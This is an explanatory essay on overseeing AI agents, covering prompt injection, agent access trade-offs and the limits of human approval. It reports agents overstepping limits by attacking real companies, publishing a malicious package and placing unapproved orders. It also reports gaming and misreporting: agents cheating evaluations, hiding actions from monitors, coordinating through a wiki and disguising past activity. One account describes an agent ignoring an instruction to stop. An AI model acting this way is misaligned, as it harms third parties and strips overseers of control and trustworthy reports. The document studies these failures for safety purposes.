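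A log of what the assistant read is more practical. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its use of tools, partly because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. The manager could learn from such a log that the assistant opened 300 messages before it drafted a contract, but not which sentence in them had changed the draft. She could therefore see all of the material and still be unable to judge how the assistant had used it.

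Wider adoption makes oversight harder. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will be far too many interactions with AI systems for people to monitor effectively.

### Information that nobody can recall

A supplier may agree to cancel an order placed by an AI assistant, but if the assistant sends the supplier a colleague's salary, whoever reads the message will still know the figure after deleting it. The user can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but this doesn't work for a salary, a diagnosis or the highest price the company would have paid.

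Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, had a flaw that could have caused leaks like this in many companies. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that an outsider could use it to reach internal emails, spreadsheets and chats without the user clicking on anything. Aim Security, a start-up, found the flaw in January 2025, named it EchoLeak and told Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had repaired the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

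Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, so the flaw exposed data but is not known to have led to theft. An attack would also have weakened oversight directly, because it would have hidden the source of the instructions and left the user unable to trace what had happened. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the basic fault was that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Gruss has a reason to stress the danger, because Aim offers its clients protection against such flaws, but David C, who works for a government agency, identifies the same cause.

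### Three properties of the office assistant

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent meets all three, an attacker can use planted text to direct it to collect private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness since 2023, including versions of ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The makers fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which is easier than stopping the model from obeying planted text.

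Meta made a design rule out of a similar list. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously and must be subject to human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because "change state" includes deleting a file or placing an order, which can do harm even if no data leaves the company.

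Once the purchasing assistant can send mail and browse, it has all three. It reads messages and price lists that strangers wrote, it can search eleven years of correspondence, and it can write to suppliers and fill in order forms. The manager can remove any one of these, and what she loses depends on which one she removes.

Suppose she removes the untrusted content by letting the assistant read only mail from colleagues and from suppliers on an approved list. It can still chase late deliveries and renew contracts, but it cannot find a new supplier or look up today's prices. Her protection then depends on the list, so if a criminal takes over an approved supplier's mailbox, the assistant will trust the criminal's messages.

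Without private data, the assistant would start each job with only a specification, such as forty tonnes of steel by March. It could browse freely and write to anyone, and an attacker who planted an instruction could steal very little. It could not have access to the company's ordering account, which is also a sensitive system. It would also lack details such as the 4% discount the company got last time or the refund one bidder still owes the company, so it would negotiate worse unless the manager supplied the background.

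Removing the assistant's power to send messages and place orders is least disruptive during office hours, when the manager can approve them herself. The assistant can still read and draft everything. She loses the work it would have done overnight, and she is protected only as long as she reads what she approves. Meta itself mentions the user who blindly confirms a warning. The block also has to cover less obvious routes. Willison points out that loading an image from the web, or showing the user a link to click, can be enough to pass information out.

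Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, which recovers some of these losses. The assistant could first collect quotes from the web with no access to the mailbox, then lose its outside connection and compare the quotes with past contracts. It could then give the manager a well-informed recommendation, but it could not bargain with the suppliers. A supplier might still hide an instruction in its price list for the assistant to rank it first. Meta says the rule does not protect against such lesser effects of prompt injection, or against an agent's own mistakes. The rule also does not address what an agent might do with its owner's data on its own initiative. An agent that read only its own company's mail and could send messages would satisfy the rule, but could still behave as the models in Anthropic's blackmail scenario did.

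### How much access a personal agent needs

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that a general personal agent needs access to nearly everything on a device. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she gave the example of booking a restaurant for a group of friends. The agent needs the calendar to find a free evening, the browser to find a restaurant, the credit card to book it, and the contacts and messages to tell everyone. She compared this to root access, the permission to do anything on a computer, but added that not every agent technically has it.

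Signal uses end-to-end encryption so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. An agent built into the operating system can read the message on the device itself, as plain text, where the encryption no longer protects it. Whittaker told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that such access "nullifies our reason for being". Bloomberg's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026) reports her warning in January 2026 that data the agent stores is also at greater risk. Even people who have never used an agent could have their messages read by one on a friend's device.

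When an interviewer asked Whittaker in 2025 whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies build them, she called it an implementation concern. Her position is therefore closer to the weak version of the trade-off, and a better implementation could in principle address her objection.

Processing data on the device would keep it away from cloud companies. Whittaker (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, objects that large language models are too big for this, although Signal itself uses a small model on the phone to blur faces in photographs. Smaller, less capable language models can also run on phones, so her objection applies mainly to the most capable agents. But local processing would not stop prompt injection, because an agent that runs entirely on a phone still has all three of Willison's properties if it reads incoming mail and can send messages.

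Scoped access, which means giving an agent only part of the data, is a more direct answer. Meta says that the assistant in its messaging apps cannot read messages unless users send them to it. Even the restaurant booking needs less access than Whittaker lists. The agent could see which evenings are free without seeing what fills the others, pay with a card limited to one deposit, and write a message for the user to paste into the group chat. An agent needs near-total access when it has standing permission to do anything the user might ask. Removing that permission limits how well it can handle tasks that nobody planned. For example, Suleyman's Christmas shopper could not learn in October that a nephew wants a telescope unless it was already reading the family chat. Whittaker also wants app developers to have an opt-out, which would let Signal refuse agents altogether.

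Restricting data can also make an agent less safe, because it may make mistakes that the missing data would have prevented. An assistant that cannot see last week's orders may buy the same steel twice. In Lynch and colleagues' fraud scenario, a fictional founder who was closing his company asked an agent on his laptop to send investors a notice based on a final sum of $180,000. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found from the company's records that the figure was too low and refused to send the notice. It could not have discovered the error if it had been given only a list of investors and a template.

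The same records were available in the runs that went badly. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 created or changed a company record in a way that could hide evidence against the founder. In another run it acted against the founder, passing facts from his files to a lawyer and then warning the investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues consider refusal safer, because the warning could not be undone and an agent may be wrong about its user's guilt. They were looking for failures, so their counts cannot show whether the extra context prevented more harm than it made possible.

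## Access to the internet

The purchasing assistant can use the company's records to tell the manager that a quote for steel is 6% higher than last year's, but it needs the internet to find out whether the market price has also risen. A connection also lets it use outside services, such as a carrier's booking system, and spend the company's money in online shops.

In *WebGPT*, an early test of internet access, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Human judges preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted answers on a Reddit question forum 69% of the time. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it was truthful more often than GPT-3 alone, although some of that gain may have come from the extra training rather than the browser.

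The browser also made the model easier to oversee. WebGPT had to quote the pages it relied on, so a judge could compare a claim with the quoted passage instead of researching the whole question. Judges could also inspect every step of the search. Nakano and colleagues warned, however, that their training rewarded references that judges found convincing, even if they did not fairly represent the evidence, and that citations made the answers look more authoritative than they were. Even so, a connection used only for reading can help people see and judge what a system does.

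### From following links to filling in forms

WebGPT could search the web through Bing, follow links and quote what it found, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model that could use forms might, for example, edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable source. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior once the model stumbled on it, even if no person had ever demonstrated it. They judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because its browser had no command for making such an edit and the model was far too weak to get around that limit. They argued that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before connecting more capable models to the web, even during training.

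In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected its chatbot ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could read pages but not submit forms, while plugins from other companies let users shop for groceries or search for flights. OpenAI warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions and might help people defraud others. Its agent Operator, released in January 2025, could click and type on almost any website. OpenAI named three sources of risk: users with bad intentions, the agent's mistakes, and hostile websites that use prompt injection. Six months later the company built the same abilities into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code.

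Over these four years, the main limit on what a model could do online shifted from its browser to its training. WebGPT could not submit a form. OpenAI let Operator do so and relied largely on training it to ask for approval first, which did not prevent the unapproved purchase mentioned earlier.

### Other people's computers

While the assistant works on the manager's files, her company decides what it can open, keeps the log and holds the backups. When it acts on another website, the site's owner does all three. The site's security then determines what the assistant can do there, so a developer who wants to keep an agent within limits relies on the security of every site it can reach.

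*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to query an FBI site for crime statistics. The statistics were public, so the harm was small, but the keys' owners had not agreed to let the agents use them.

The owners of these sites don't have the agent's log and can't switch the agent off. From May to July, agents made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. The teacher could delete the edits but had to work out who operated the agents before asking them to stop. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies using agents keep records for investigators to request, but these records are useful only once someone knows whose agent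 was involved.

### An open connection in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the fullest account of agents misusing internet access that their operators had deliberately given them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers tests in late July 2026 in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the computing environment that limits what they can reach. According to OpenAI (2026), which made one of the seven models, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how the agents could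 use the open internet.

AISI examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Its figures break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

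In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people to pressure one of them, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it ran it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

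The people who stopped the worst outcome had not agreed to take part in a test and did not know one was happening. AISI noticed only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. It then ended every run within about an hour. AISI could therefore have stopped the agents at any time, but for three days nobody there saw a reason to. To reverse the effects, AISI needed the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

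Internet access also let separate agents help each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. This makes ten in 122 a poor estimate of how often a new agent would behave like this, even in the same test.

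AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although it also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found the outcome entirely unsurprising because AISI had combined an open internet connection with disabled filters. AISI partly agrees. It accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Nakano and colleagues asked for this kind of review in 2021.

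### A connection nobody meant to supply

Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, intended its tests to have no internet access, and the models were told in their instructions that they had none. A configuration error left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models used it.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further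 into the company's infrastructure. The model had not targeted the company and did not know it existed. In the third case, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The maintainer in AISI's test refused code that needed approval, but these organisations had no similar opportunity to refuse.

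Anthropic had not noticed either. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. The first search had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It had a record of everything Claude did in January, but the record provided no oversight for about seven months because nobody had looked at the right part of it.

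The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure was one in twelve. This roughly two-thousandfold difference doesn't measure the relative danger of intended and accidental access, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained a connection, whether or not it did, while AISI gave all its agents internet access.

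The two Anthropic reports also give different explanations of the cause. In July the company thought that Claude had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later withdrew the claim about what Claude had believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

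Anthropic now describes both biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, and also believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. These explanations are compatible, because in a sealed test the same reckless model would have attacked only fictional companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to isolate cyber tests by default and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim turns out to be false, as it did here, it no longer tells the model what to do.

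### A wiki as a message board

In September 2026, the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter revealed in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026), but the agents made more than 15,000 in about two months (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). They exchanged advice on how to cheat on the tasks OpenAI was using to evaluate them and how to hide their actions from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others.

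Business Today (2026) reported that the agents had only read access to the internet. Nakano and colleagues had relied on a similar limit for WebGPT, and they too had described the danger of a model editing a wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* advises businesses not to treat nominally read-only access as a complete boundary. This advice is sound in general because loading a page sends a request to someone else's server, and the agent's developer does not control what that server does with it.

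A shared message board makes each agent harder to oversee. A reviewer who reads one agent's log may see a sudden change of approach without seeing the cause, which was a message that another agent wrote a week earlier. Shutting down the agent that wrote a message doesn't remove the message. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to find such channels more often, and worries that communication could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. The wiki is good evidence for the first concern but weaker evidence for the second, since the messages that Nolan describes were mostly about completing the assigned tasks. Redwood Research reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 other OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also communicated through a message board, and that 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing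 AI models.

A group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, worked out where the edits had come from. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though anyone can choose such a name. They also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company, and inferred that its staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. The wiki's moderators had spent part of June deleting the agents' pages without any public explanation from OpenAI.

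Researchers soon traced similar activity to more than ten other sites, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Nolan reports that agents exchanged over 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University displayed the agents' queries about crime data, along with someone's access key.

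### Tests and ordinary products

The two sets of cyber tests are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would attack a stranger's server. Few users ask an assistant to attack a network, and commercial products normally keep the filters that AISI and Irregular's clients had switched off. Anthropic also points out that cyber tests favour models that persist and work around obstacles, and that testers run the tests many thousands of times, so rare behaviour has more chances to appear. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

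Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and that the checks in an autonomous mode of its coding product would have blocked two. This is encouraging, but the company was testing its safeguards on attacks it already knew about. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

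The wiki incident is closer to ordinary use. Looking up cancer rates or crime figures is normal work for a research assistant, and nobody had told those agents to attack anything. But many of them faced the same evaluation tasks and could gain from each other's answers, while a single office assistant comparing steel prices has less use for a message board. A company running thousands of copies of an agent on similar jobs would be in a position more like OpenAI's.

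Newer models are not reliably better or worse in this respect. When Anthropic recreated the Irregular scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

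A buyer cannot rely on a brief test of an agent before use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only during monitored internal use. Long runs on a network are hard to reproduce in a short review, so the institute wants control to depend more on staged release and live monitoring.

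The known harms from everyday use are much smaller. Claw Times, a minor site relaying a report by the news outlet Semafor, describes an agent with email access that placed a £1,426 catering order without anyone's approval. Its operators then removed that access. Nobody had switched off a filter or set the agent an impossible task, and the caterer had good reason to think the order was genuine. The maintainer in AISI's test could become suspicious because a stranger was offering him code, but a supplier has no such warning when an order comes from the purchasing manager's usual address.

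## Autonomy and the limits of human review

The purchasing manager could stop a mistaken order if she read every action before the assistant took it. Suppose the assistant takes 600 actions in an hour, counting every search, opened file and message, and she needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour of its work would take her two and a half hours, and to keep pace she would have to judge an action every six seconds without a break.

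If the assistant waits while its user reviews each action, an hour of its work takes three and a half hours, and the user gets little else done. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At 600 actions an hour, an average user would need 50 hours a week to review everything.

Fifteen seconds is only an average. The manager can approve a search for steel prices at a glance, but a clause in a three-year contract may take her twenty minutes and a call to a lawyer. The calculation also holds only if she reads the six-hundredth action as carefully as the first. Long before anyone built an AI agent, psychologists who studied automated factories and cockpits doubted that people could do this.

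### The person who watches a machine

Engineers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, and then they ask a person to check that the machine is running it well. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this works badly. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

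A computer may also process more factors than its overseer can, and do so faster. The overseer then cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the human monitor has "an impossible task".

Taking over from a machine is hard too. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also need to know what the process is doing, and those who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A purchasing manager who has let her assistant negotiate for a year, and then learns that one of nine negotiations has gone wrong, lacks both recent practice and knowledge of where that negotiation stands. Bainbridge concluded that the most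 successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments where the additional automation moved the machine from analysing information to choosing actions.

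These figures fit the purchasing office well, since the assistant made the same change when it went from searching the mailbox to proposing orders. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how well people took over. Rank correlations also show an effect's direction but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. Experiments with AI agents avoid part of this problem.

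### One dangerous command

The largest such experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, approves or blocks each of the agent's actions. To compare the check with human review, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and answered approval prompts as they went. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what.

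Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command itself never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
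| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the check's rate did not change.

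About five out of six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Most of them seem to have treated the prompts as a formality from the start. The common explanation, approval fatigue, is that people stop reading prompts after answering many of them. This fits the fall from 17% to 5% but cannot explain the early approvals, so shorter sessions or more breaks would recover only a small part of the loss.

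The testers had less reason to be careful than most users do, because they were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a database had been wiped. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would catch commands that threatened their own work. But developers could catch several times as many as the testers did and still catch fewer than the check, which caught 89%.

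Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The announcement also includes some evidence from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review such changes more carefully than they answer ordinary approval prompts.

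### Approval as a habit

Some evidence suggests that people review whole plans more critically than single steps. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, users see a plan once, before the work begins, and can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt appears in the middle of the work and covers only one step.

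A prompt may also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the file, so even a careful reader can approve something harmful.

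Older software had similar problems. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which few people read or understood their phones' permission screens, and people accepted consent forms because the forms resembled familiar boilerplate. It also cites recent work on "approval laundering", in which an agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

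Many users reduce permission prompts by writing standing rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let it run some commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Under these rules and settings, a dangerous command can run without the user having a chance to judge it.

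Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide what to approve. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the aim of working faster.

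These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overrate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse. But about three-quarters of respondents said they check a request more carefully if it would write or delete files or give the agent greater privileges, and 63.6% said they do so if it is unexpected. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against relying on past approvals to teach software what users want. A user who has clicked "allow" a hundred times may have been tired or late for a deadline, so the clicks are poor evidence that she wants the software to allow the same thing in future.

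Per-action approval worked better in a smaller experiment with everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or rejected each action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions.

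That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and several differences could explain the gap. Well over a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Participants also had only 18 prompts to review, all in plain language. The stakes were easier to understand too, since people don't need technical knowledge to see that a lounge pass costs money. Some participants may have approved the pass because they liked the idea. Together, the two results suggest that people review best when there is little to review, when they understand it and when problems are common. None of these conditions holds when an agent takes hundreds of technical steps and seldom errs.

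Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules beforehand. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. It is unclear why they approved so much, but they may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. Some of this group were recruited later rather than randomly assigned, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people mostly chose "ask".

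The *Singapore Consensus* reports that companies selling agents acknowledge the problem. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, it says, and Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit fatigue by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

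### From approving to watching

A user who stops answering prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the reviewer experiment, analysed millions of interactions to see how people divide their attention between these methods.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have become longer. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had arrived. The earlier rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were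 also granting more autonomy.

New users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Because the company thinks what matters is "being in a position to intervene when it matters", it advises governments against requiring people to approve every action.

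The interruption figures give this reading less support than they seem to. A user who must approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, and a refusal does not count as an interruption. Once she turns approval prompts off, interrupting is her only way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she stopped the agent less often overall.

Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting also weakens the case. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If the 32% share is the same for all users, new users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%. The difference is little more than one turn in a hundred, and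 many of these corrections probably had nothing to do with safety.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have differed from other users from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company regards both this decline and the rise in customers' interruptions as encouraging. Either could be, but a count of interventions cannot measure oversight without knowing how many errors there were to catch.

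In data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, however, human involvement was lower on complex tasks, which are also harder to judge afterwards. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's explanation, consistent with the arithmetic above, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply.

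The practitioners' survey supports Anthropic's interpretation for some users and contradicts it for others. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% check the result at the end. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's written reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed. One interviewee, three hours from a deadline, described reading nothing, testing whether the program worked and shipping it.

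Watching an agent also works only if the person can stop it before it does harm. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting on her real inbox. It began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Software developers are in a better position than most because they can usually test a change and restore an earlier version. The purchasing manager cannot undo an order once the supplier has bought the steel for it.

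No one has published the share of dangerous actions that people catch by watching. Someone could measure it by repeating the August experiment in sessions without prompts, planting a dangerous action and counting how many testers interrupt in time. Until then, the evidence supports Anthropic's doubts about approving every action, but not the assumption that watching works better. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance suggests that watching works poorly during the longest turns, when the agent runs for 45 minutes and usually does nothing wrong.

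### Why an agent would ask

The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts these questions as a form of oversight but warns that the agent may not be asking them at the right moments.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to ask a human before acting. In the model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. Its objective is the same as the human's, but it is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

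If the robot decides alone, its best policy is to act if the action is good on average and otherwise do nothing. This is worth max(E[*U*], 0), where *U* is the value of the action and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot waits for a human who knows *U* and chooses rationally, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. This is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of deciding alone, and is strictly more if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

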